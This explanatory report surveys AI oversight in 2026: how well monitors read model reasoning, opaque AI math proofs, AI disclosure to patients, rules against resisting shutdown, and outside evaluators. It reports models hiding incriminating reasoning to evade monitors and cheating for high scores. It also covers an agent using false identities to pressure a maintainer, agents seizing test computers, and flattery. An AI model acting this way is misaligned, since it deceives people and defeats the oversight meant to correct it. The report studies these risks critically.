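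Most of the leading models were fairly easy to monitor, and longer reasoning generally made monitoring easier. In almost every setting, reading the reasoning worked much better than looking only at actions and answers. Monitors did badly on some tests, including one of whether models adjusted their judgements to please the user. Reinforcement learning did not seem to make models much harder to monitor, though OpenAI had examined only two training runs and warned that much larger ones might.

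OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. Using the smaller model takes more computing and slightly lowers ability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Asking the model follow-up questions also helped, but mainly when the monitor could read the model's reasoning about the question as well as its reply, since models revealed more in their reasoning than they told the user.

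People can't read everything that large numbers of AI agents write, so AI monitors have to choose what to show them. Suppose one task in 1,000 involves misconduct, and a monitor catches 90 percent of these cases but also flags 1 percent of innocent tasks. In 10,000 tasks, it would flag 9 cases of misconduct and about 100 innocent tasks. People would have to investigate all of these and understand the reasoning in each well enough to tell whether it involved misconduct.

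### The decline reported for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's earlier post *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* called it reassuring that models had trouble controlling what they wrote in their reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra reported that the new model controlled its reasoning text better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

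OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade its monitors. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. However, a fall in flags is hard to interpret when monitoring has also become less reliable. If a monitor catches 80 percent of misconduct and flags 8 cases, there were probably about 10. If it flags 4 cases for the next model, that model may have misbehaved 5 times, or 10 times with the monitor catching only 40 percent. To the extent that OpenAI's flags depend on written reasoning, they can't show which happened. Tests that measure misconduct independently of the monitor would be better evidence.

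Press reports about Astra's design also alarmed some outside experts. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* that part of the model passes information through the same layers several times without writing anything in between. Several of the experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, though they did not claim that it necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Pachocki said that OpenAI had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible, and that monitoring might become harder for unrelated reasons. OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but that this was unintentional, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*.

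In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki gives three reasons for the decline:

- *Reasoning now mixes with communication.* Models increasingly reason while they talk to people, work with other AI systems and use tools. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning free from supervision.
- *Models understand their own reasoning better.* They have become more able to reason about it and manipulate it.
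- *Models need to write less.* Better initial training has made them much more capable even when they write out no reasoning at all.

The last of these is perhaps the most serious for a system far ahead of people, because it could reach a difficult conclusion without writing any text for a monitor to read. It also weakens the original argument for monitoring, which relied on the model needing to write in order to think. People would at first be unable to see the hidden reasoning, and if better tools revealed it, they might still be unable to understand it.

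Pachocki hopes to slow the decline by better understanding how different training goals interact and by training monitors that can also examine a model's internal activity. Such a monitor might detect an intention that the model never wrote down. But people could not confirm its warning by reading the model's reasoning, so they would first have to test the monitor on models with known misconduct.

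## What the record of deployed systems shows

Mathematicians already have to decide whether to accept AI arguments that nobody has followed. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, on subjects from geometry to theoretical computer science. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Experts usually need months or years to review a major result, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

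### How much a machine had checked

Fewer than half of the results in the manuscripts had a machine-checkable proof in Lean, though published figures differ. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on AI and mathematics, puts the share at about a third. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites OpenAI's repository for a figure of about 42 percent of the main results. The higher figure may include formal proofs that OpenAI added later, or it may reflect a different way of counting results.

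On 7 October, a day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of one sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. The company said it had found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits experts with spotting the sign error.

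Seventeen of the 722 manuscripts, about 2 percent, are known to be faulty, but the actual error rate is unknown because nobody had read all the others. Infobae quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expects most of the results to turn out correct or fixable. He expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries mainly about proofs without a formal version.

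The machine-checked results are a poor guide to the rest. Suppose 5 percent of the main results are false. A false result can't have a valid formal proof, as long as the formal statement is right, so all the false results are among the 58 percent without a formal proof. About 9 percent of the results in that group would then be false (5/58 ≈ 0.086).

Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. A track record is only useful if it includes failures. If the model had produced confident but wrong proofs for 500 other problems, and OpenAI's staff had thrown them away, an unchecked manuscript would deserve much less trust than if the model had reported that it was stuck.

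A formal check also doesn't cover a company's claims about a result's importance. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results OpenAI had announced in August used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had said in its press release that there had been no progress on the problems for at least a decade.

### Accepting proofs that nobody has understood

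One of the October manuscripts claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture. On standard assumptions, the conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, no efficient method can find even slightly better approximate answers than a well-known technique does. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that this proof had a Lean certificate, but that humans appeared to have understood almost none of the new proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help".

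Moshkovitz asked GPT-6 Astra what one of the proof's main components was meant to do, and it assembled an answer from claims scattered through the paper. She called the central construction alien but thought that mathematicians could learn a lot from it and that a more natural proof might exist. Her difficulties suggest that the proof was opaque as written, but not that it was incomprehensible, since she might have followed a better-written version.

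Other readers had mixed experiences. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him, while Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the ones he saw were better at citing other people's work. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

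Mathematicians can also misjudge what a machine has checked. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven that carry a million-dollar prize. In its paper, OpenAI argues that the standard equations for fluid flow can break down, with some values becoming infinite in finite time. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compared the paper with the Lean code OpenAI released with it. The code often assumes stricter limits on how quickly certain functions change than the paper does, so it proves weaker results than the corresponding statements in the paper. The formal check therefore doesn't show that the written proof is correct.

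Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, the Cambridge mathematician who led the comparison, still thinks the Lean code solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, a machine has checked only the Lean proof, which people can't easily read, and not the one they can try to read.

*Unit* (2026), which presents a new proof checker, suggests matching each step of a very detailed written proof with a named piece of the formal proof to make the two easier to compare. It warns that the two arguments may still differ even if everything in its reports agrees. People would still have to judge whether the translation was faithful.

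This matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. She can ignore the written proof, but she needs the formal *statement* to match the problem. Five physicists took this approach with OpenAI's next big claim. On 26 October, the company announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Such a proof would solve half of another million-dollar problem.

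According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicists checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, addressed the right problem, and on 10 November they declared themselves satisfied. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. OpenAI had not released that proof, so nobody outside could try to understand it.

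The committee openly replaced understanding with verification. This was fairly safe because only the statement of the problem needed human judgement, and it was small enough for five people to examine. The decision also carried little practical risk. Physicists already trusted the theory because its predictions match experiments extremely well, and the physicist Edward Witten doubts that the proof will change how they work.

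On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that he published 17 million lines of Lean code and no ordinary paper. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had accepted every step. An invalid step could have passed only if all of those programs had undetected bugs. The hypothesis takes only a line or two to state, so experts can read the formal version and confirm that it matches.

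Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge started with two ideas from a simplified setting and guided the work to the matching situation for the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end. He expects mathematicians to simplify the argument enormously, perhaps very soon. A person therefore supplied part of the idea and could describe the strategy to colleagues. The proof is far too long for anyone to have read, but people may eventually be able to understand it.

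Companies have continued to publish this way. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both released proofs of another old conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, three days later. Three independently written programs had checked Anthropic's proof, but there was no record yet of a full review by human experts.

### What mathematicians lose without understanding

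Mathematicians have long relied on a proof that nobody fully understands. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a result about the basic building blocks of symmetry, took many people many years and fills tens of thousands of pages. According to Quanta Magazine, no one had ever understood all of it. In November 2026, the start-up Axiom Math announced that its AI had translated the whole proof into formal code and, in the process, found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers. Mathematicians who had relied on one another's expertise for decades now have better evidence that the result is true.

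A formal proof doesn't give mathematicians everything they want from a proof, though. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, says that one of OpenAI's October results, a special case of the Hodge conjecture, spared the number theorist Dongryul Kim several technical difficulties in his own work. Kim was glad to have the result, but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof yet, and experts had not finished checking it. If it is wrong, whatever he has built on it may be wrong too, just as one sign error invalidated three of the October papers.

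Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told the same newspaper that the purpose of mathematics has always been to build and understand structures as well as to prove results. Someone who understands why a theorem holds can often adapt the idea to a problem that the theorem doesn't cover. The Live Science opinion article *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* makes a similar point and suggests that universities should reward the judgement needed to find the useful ideas in AI proofs.

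Even a theorem that everyone accepts may not give people a way to do anything. In 2007, Aaronson asked whether a quantum computer with the right helper could efficiently carry out any operation. One of the October papers shows that it could, but it proves only that a suitable helper exists for each operation and gives no efficient way to construct it.

Mathematicians can therefore now rely on verification instead of understanding when deciding whether to *believe* a result. This works because they agree on what counts as a proof and can read the statement they are checking. The water-supply panel has no equivalent test for its forecast.

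### Whether explanation can keep up

In *Science* in June 2026, Horvitz and West argued that the time for building intelligible AI is running out. Developments over the following months gave their argument some support. Quanta Magazine reports that in September a swarm of Anthropic's agents took 11 days to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into formal code, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. People's reading speed has not increased at a similar rate. OpenAI published ten summaries of its model's reasoning for 372 families of results.

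Competition may make this worse. A company that can win acceptance with a formal proof alone has less reason to write a readable one, especially if a rival might publish first. OpenAI has promised better explanations in future releases and funding for workshops where people can study AI results. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI called publication the start of a process, and said people would need time to understand the work and connect it to existing knowledge.

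In *The Legibility Problem*, the computational biologist Carter has the same worry about science more broadly. Carter thinks AI systems may come to express discoveries in concepts that don't correspond to human ones, or in forms that suit other AI systems better than people. He proposes building other systems to explain discoveries rather than make them, because discoveries "that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed". He does not think researchers should slow down.

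That last claim is too strong. Carter's own example is metformin, a diabetes drug that people have taken for over 70 years although nobody fully understands how it works. He replies, in effect, that metformin came from a long series of human experiments, and that AI discoveries may not. But a hospital could test an AI system's drug in an ordinary trial even if nobody could understand the reasons for choosing the molecule.

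Moshkovitz's exchange with Astra is an early version of Carter's explaining system. She is an expert in the field and had a paper to compare the answers with. Someone without those advantages would have to trust the explainer, with no easy way to tell a faithful explanation from one that is only plausible.

### What patients are told

Doctors and researchers already use AI systems in diagnosis and clinical trials, but patients can take this into account only if someone tells them. *Decoding Informed Consent* (Ramos, 2026) summarises a study by Hankun Su and colleagues of the consent documents for 114 registered clinical trials involving AI. In 66 of them, or 58 percent, the researchers had not stated what type of AI system they were using or what it was for. Almost 89 percent of the documents described possible benefits, but 21 left out the risks.

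Only 16 of the consent documents met basic standards for length and readability. Those for riskier trials were no easier to read, even though bioethicists usually recommend taking more care over consent when more is at stake. About 45 percent of the documents had no clear policy on what would happen to participants' data if they withdrew, and fewer than 4 percent gave them a choice.

The difficulty of understanding AI doesn't explain any of these gaps. A researcher can write "a computer program will read your scan, and it sometimes misses tumours" without knowing anything about neural networks. Su and colleagues propose a checklist that asks for the type of system, its role and how independently it acts. They also want risks to be as prominent as benefits, and participants to get updates if the system changes during the trial. Such updates would partly answer Steinberg's objection that people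 can't consent to what a system will become.

The study is limited because a document doesn't show what researchers said in person or what participants understood. It also covers trials, which have written consent documents to review. Routine care may involve less disclosure. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* describes tuberculosis screening in Tanzania with software that reads chest X-rays, which health workers can use where no trained reader is available. In an early test, the software gave a patient with tuberculosis a higher score than a comparison patient about 84 percent of the time.

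According to the paper, nobody tells these patients that software has read their X-ray or how often it makes mistakes, and they have no formal way to ask for a human opinion. A patient whom the software wrongly clears may go home untreated and infect others. In Zambia, researchers have shown that similar tools are accurate, but their studies don't discuss whether patients knew about the tools. In Ghana, people describe their symptoms to chatbots on their phones and may be unable to tell that an AI system is assessing them.

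The paper relies on published documents rather than patient interviews, and it acknowledges that nobody has systematically studied how patients in the region understand these systems. Its account of what patients know is therefore partly inferred from how the programmes work. The software may also be a great improvement for people who would otherwise have no one to read their X-rays. That is a reason to use it, but it doesn't justify keeping quiet about its use.

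Patients are in a weaker position than mathematicians here. Any mathematician who doubts the Riemann proof can run a checker on the code herself. A patient has to rely on someone else having tested the software, and she can't ask about those tests unless she knows software was used.

### Rules for disagreeing and for stopping

AI companies have published rules for what their models should do when people refuse their advice or tell them to stop. Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude may disagree with the people in charge of it, including Anthropic, by objecting, suggesting alternatives, asking for further authorisation or declining to take part. It may not resist shutdown or retraining, and it may not lie, sabotage the work or copy itself elsewhere to get its way.

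The constitution's reasons apply almost directly to the water-supply example. Anthropic accepts that Claude might be confident, and perhaps correct, that acting against its overseers would do good. It also accepts that people might agree if they had Claude's evidence. But they don't have it, and Anthropic wants people to be able to trust Claude on the evidence they do have. The company adds that its training methods are imperfect, so a model could have bad values without knowing it. On this view, hypothetical consent doesn't justify an override, even when the system is right about what people would want.

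The constitution also limits how Claude may influence people. Claude may offer evidence and sound arguments, and may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass someone's judgement. Anthropic suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would not be comfortable telling a person how it was influencing her. This test would catch a system that secretly chose a reassuring tone to win the panel's vote, but not one that openly gave the panel an argument too long to check.

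The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec allow a model to pursue only goals that follow from its instructions and the Spec itself. The model must not adopt goals of its own, such as evading shutdown or enforcing morality. It also must not steer users towards its own agenda, whether by manipulating them, hiding relevant facts or emphasising some facts over others, even if everything it says is true.

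Rules like these have some of the drawbacks of obedience that critics of corrigibility object to. If the panel refuses a compound that would have worked, a model that follows either document abides by the refusal.

### How well models follow the rules

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow their developers' published rules. The study used an AI model to write 20 prompts for each of 118 statements from three sets of rules. Each developer's own model then judged whether its replies complied, on the reasoning that a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules by that developer's standards.

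| Developer | Rules tested | Number of statements | Replies judged to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023 constitution | 49 | 81.6% |
| OpenAI | 2025 Model Spec | 46 | 75.9% |
| Google | 2022 rules for Sparrow, an early chatbot | 23 | 64% |

These scores don't rank the companies fairly, because each had different rules, and Google's were written for a different system. They also don't show how often models break the rules in everyday use, because the researchers chose prompts that would produce both good and bad replies. The models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are much older than the leading models of late 2026. The test scored only written replies, so it is weak evidence of what an agent would do if someone tried to stop it halfway through a long task.

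Some of the failures came from the rules. In its document, OpenAI told models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to avoid overstepping and to give only general advice. When a prompt described an emergency, several models explained how to perform cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), and the AI judges marked them down for being too specific. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording, since the person in danger needed CPR. A rule against overstepping will sometimes forbid the right action, but it would forbid very little if it made an exception for every helpful action.

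GPT-4.1 also scored lower on OpenAI's rule against political manipulation than on most of the company's other rules. A company may break its own rules by accident. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter users more, contrary to the Model Spec. OpenAI attributed this to how it had weighted different kinds of feedback in training.

### Deception and unauthorised action

Tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, have produced more serious violations. In a case that became public in August 2026, an agent being tested by the UK government's AI Security Institute used false identities to press a software maintainer to accept its code. The maintainer, who decides which changes go into a shared program, refused.

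False identities make one source look like several independent ones, which exploits people's reasonable habit of giving weight to agreement. This is manipulation under the working definition, and it would break Anthropic's rules. A maintainer can also read and test the code, so she can have grounds for refusing regardless of who is asking. The water-supply panel would have a harder time, because it might have little besides outside opinions to rely on.

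Paul Christiano, who co-invented debate as an oversight method, discussed wider evidence of this kind in three public lectures in November 2026. According to the published transcript's opening summary, he argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Developers who penalise cheating sometimes get models that cheat more cleverly. He calls the available fixes promising but partial.

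One of Christiano's main examples is an incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running the test. He thinks this followed almost the same course as an attempt to seize power would. The two differences were that the agents did not come to treat people as obstacles and did not aim for complete control.

Christiano also puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build the technology as quickly and easily as they can. He says that no model or comparable past event supports any particular number, so his estimate is an expert's judgement and much weaker evidence than the incidents. The incidents show that agents sometimes go well beyond what people have authorised and may deceive someone who stands in their way. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because researchers often design tests to provoke bad behaviour.

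These incidents also provide little evidence about benevolent override. There is no sign in them that the agent broke the rules to benefit the people who had set them, or that it knew better than they did what was good for them. Someone who thinks a wise system should sometimes overrule people could fairly reply that these systems were not wise. But the incidents do make it harder to trust a system's good intentions, since a system that had learned to seek approval for its proposals could argue as earnestly as a well-meaning one that it was protecting the city.

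Better evidence would come from cases where a system disagreed with a refusal but complied with it, and people later found out whether the system had been right. A health department could keep a list of these cases without giving the system control of anything. If the system was right in 90 of 100 such disagreements, the department would have a strong reason to listen to it more carefully, and would also know of ten cases where overriding the refusal would have been a mistake.

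## Surveys and proposals on public consent

Patients who don't know that software read their X-ray can't accept or refuse its use. Researchers can ask people what they would accept if they knew. One team asked about an AI system that conducts the consent conversation.

### An experiment on surgical consent

In *Is Consent-GPT valid?* (2025), Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues told 376 British adults about Robin, an imaginary patient who needs a diseased gallbladder removed. All participants read the same conversation, written by GPT-4, in which Robin learns about the operation's risks, benefits and alternatives. The researchers randomly split participants into thirds and told one group that Robin was talking to the surgeon, another that it was a junior doctor, and the last that it was an AI app called Consent-GPT. In every version, the surgeon checked the paperwork before operating.

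Participants rated their agreement with several statements from 0 to 100. They also imagined that a known complication had occurred and said whether Robin would be justified in suing the hospital.

| Who Robin talked to | Agreed that consent was valid | Would be satisfied with the process | Median support for suing if Robin had been warned | Median support for suing if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
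| Surgeon | 97.6% | 96.8% | 10 | 75 |
| Junior doctor | 96.2% | 93.1% | 10 | 71 |
| Consent-GPT | 87.6% | 59.5% | 20 | 81 |

Most people accepted the app's version as valid consent, though many disliked the process. The warning mattered far more than who gave it. Omitting the warning raised median support for suing by more than 60 points in all three groups. This fits the view that consent depends mainly on knowing the stakes.

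The groups also differed in how much time Robin had to ask questions. One group read that Robin had ten minutes with a doctor on the morning of the operation, and the other that Robin could use the app at any time for two weeks beforehand. The extra time should have helped the app, so people might have rated it even lower if the time had been equal. The oldest participant was 60, so the sample left out many of the people who have surgery. The surgeon in the story fully understood the operation, so the experiment is weak evidence about advice that no human can check.

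People's ratings also can't show whether consent is valid. Allen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Joanna Demaree-Cotton and Roseanna Sommers, which found that laypeople often care more about whether someone is able to make an autonomous decision than whether she makes an informed one. By that standard, the water-supply panel could validly approve almost anything, even if its members were uninformed.

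### Whether patients want to know about AI

Participants trusted their doctors to give accurate medical advice much more than they trusted a specialised medical AI system (8.4 versus 4.1 on a ten-point scale). Other research that Allen and colleagues review similarly finds that patients tend to prefer human-led decisions and explainable AI systems, even when these are slightly less accurate. Patients accept AI help with diagnosis but want a clinician to make the final decision.

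A patient can act on these preferences only if someone tells her that AI is involved. Many legal systems require doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know. More than a third of the Consent-GPT group said they would be dissatisfied with the process, which is some evidence that the use of AI matters to patients, though an app that explains an operation is different from a system that recommends one.

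Telling patients that AI is involved may make them less satisfied. In one study, readers who didn't know the source often rated a chatbot's answers to medical questions as more empathetic than doctors' answers. In the surgery experiment, people rated the same conversation lower when they thought an AI system had conducted it. A hospital that wants high satisfaction scores therefore has a reason not to tell patients, and high scores from patients who weren't told would be poor evidence that they agreed to the use of AI.

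Some participants explained their unease. One thought Robin might have picked up on a doctor's body language and asked more questions if the doctor had been there in person. Others suggested combining the app with a human conversation. These comments were not about whether people could follow the system's reasoning, which may matter less to patients than to philosophers.

### A demand for public consent to superintelligence

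Unlike Robin, who could refuse the operation, people cannot opt out of a world that contains superintelligence. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes the institute's definition, AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The prohibition would last until there was both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

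More than 133,000 people had signed by the time Rost wrote about the statement in 2026. That is about one person in 60,000 worldwide, and signatories choose themselves, so the number is weak evidence of public opinion. A poll of 2,000 American adults, which the institute published around the same time, is better evidence. In it, 64 percent said developers should not build superhuman AI until someone proves it safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5 percent wanted it built as quickly as possible.

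The 64 percent includes both people who would accept superhuman AI under some conditions and people who would never accept it. The poll also doesn't show what proof of safety would satisfy respondents, and it covers only American opinion. Still, it suggests that developers in the United States would be wrong to assume they already have the public's agreement.

Rost reports that the UK's House of Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligence in early 2026. In September, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they planned to introduce a bill to ban superintelligence, according to CBS News.

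### Superintelligence as an imposition

Rost notes that several prominent researchers have argued that building superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent would be an impermissible imposition. This argument can rest on the ordinary moral judgement that people may not expose others to serious danger without their agreement. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that there was more than a 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. With about eight billion people alive, a 10 percent chance of killing everyone means 800 million expected deaths. No ethics committee would approve a medical trial with a comparable risk, even for volunteers.

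Other experts think the danger is much more remote. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that current systems are nowhere near humans' general capabilities. But the argument holds even if the risk is lower than Hubinger's estimate. A chance of one in a thousand would still mean eight million deaths on average, and nobody could avoid the risk by moving away.

One objection is that no technology has ever had this kind of consent. The world never voted on electricity or cars, and cars kill pedestrians who have never owned one. If every new risk required everyone's agreement, there would be very little new technology. Past practice may have been wrong, however, and governments could respond to the first car accidents with speed limits and seat belts, whereas people might be unable to correct a superintelligent system after its first serious failure. The argument for requiring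 consent is more plausible if it applies only to risks that are both enormous and irreversible.

Waiting also affects people who haven't agreed to wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in this forecast, but the point doesn't depend on his motives. Someone who believes that exposing people to danger is worse than failing to rescue them can still favour a prohibition, but has to accept that some patients may die because of it.

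A vote would not solve the problem of consent either. If 60 percent of humanity approved, the other 3.2 billion people would still face the risk, and if consent means waiving one's own claim against others, the majority can't waive it for them. Requiring unanimity would let one person block a cure for everyone else. Democracies usually accept outvoting a minority partly because the minority can try to reverse the decision later. An irreversible decision removes that option, so it arguably needs much more than a bare majority. The statement's "public buy-in" is a weaker requirement than everyone's consent, and the statement doesn't specify how much support would be enough.

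The public also probably can't give informed consent when experts can't predict the outcome. Pachocki describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company, and says it is becoming harder to know exactly how capable the systems are. People can knowingly accept a gamble, as the panel could with its unchecked forecast, but only if they have at least a rough idea of the odds and the possible losses.

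This objection doesn't help developers much. If they need people's consent and nobody knows enough to give it, they don't have permission. They would have to argue that consent isn't necessary, for instance because a legitimate government can authorise the risk. The government would then need someone to tell it how large the risk was.

### Safety bars

Pachocki proposes requiring developers to meet "safety bars" to continue development. Companies already have policies that require stronger safeguards as their models become more capable, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. He wants to turn these into widely mandated standards, which independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Until shared standards exist, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. He thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring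 well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

*An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* quotes Micah Carroll, who works at OpenAI on preparing for AI systems that improve themselves. Carroll doubts that voluntary slowdowns are enough, because it is hard to rely on every company to slow down when necessary. He expects more incidents without shared standards and some way to see whether companies meet them.

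Key4biz's *Capo scienziato di OpenAI avverte* makes a more political criticism. It argues that OpenAI warns about the race while helping to lead it, and that describing progress as almost a law of nature draws attention away from who decided to accelerate and who bears the consequences. A safety standard doesn't answer those questions. Auditors can measure whether a system meets the standard, but someone must still decide what risks people should bear, such as a one in a thousand or one in a million chance of catastrophe. If companies or auditors decide that alone, they do so without authority delegated by the public.

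### Embedded evaluators

Amodei proposed in September 2026 that every leading AI company should give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and how the company trains them. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would adopt the idea too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

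Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given this access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its findings without prior approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few predefined categories, but according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

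Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic has three levels of access. Groups at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out limited reviews and need the company's approval to publish. Groups at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. Only METR has reached the top level so far.

Even METR's team doesn't normally see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because the evaluators may also work for its competitors, though the company says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. Withholding them could matter a great deal, because a model's design can affect how much of its reasoning it writes down, and an evaluator who doesn't know the design may not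 know what a monitor is missing.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that six people can't audit a leading AI company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of experience with the process, while METR's team will struggle to keep up with its reading. Suppose five internal documents contain evidence of a serious problem, and the team has time to read 2 percent of all documents, chosen at random. It has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing at least one of them (1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096). Evaluators should do much better if they know where to look and employees are free to point them there.

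Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed legislation that would require embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and audits, slow the pace of development, and limit how fast AI systems can improve their own successors. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September, advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* notes that Amodei presents these principles as a minimum, but considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate".

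Amodei wrote in his first essay that society must have a say in how people use AI and needs time to deliberate publicly. In the second, he argues that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible. Under his plan, the public would therefore have more influence over how companies build advanced AI than over whether they build it. The Future of Life Institute's statement would let the public stop companies from building it.

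### What an auditor would have to check

If the water-supply panel handed its decision to an auditor who also had to take the forecast on trust, the panel would be no better informed. More auditors would not help if they all lacked the same understanding, because, as Rost argues, their checks would fail together. Auditors can make delegated consent meaningful only by checking what people can verify without following the system's reasoning.

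A company's conduct is the easiest of these to verify. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, says embedded evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. For example, they can confirm that the model in use is the one they tested and that the company reported every incident. But a company could follow its own rules and still build something dangerous if the rules were too weak.

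Auditors therefore also need to test the safety tests. Infobae reports that Anthropic expects its evaluators to be able to recognise when a test has failed, for instance because a model is only pretending to be aligned. One way to check this is to build models with known faults and see whether the tests catch them. If the tests missed 6 percent of such faults, they would have less than a 5 percent chance of catching all of 50 planted faults (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045), so a perfect score would be fairly good evidence of a lower miss rate. That evidence would apply only to faults like the planted ones, and a far more capable system might have faults that nobody had thought to plant.

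To check a claim like the panel's forecast, the auditor would need the system's complete track record, with each prediction recorded before its outcome was known, and details of any later changes to the system. She would also need to be independent of the company. Independence is one of Anthropic's conditions for evaluators, but Anthropic still chooses who gets access and can set the terms.

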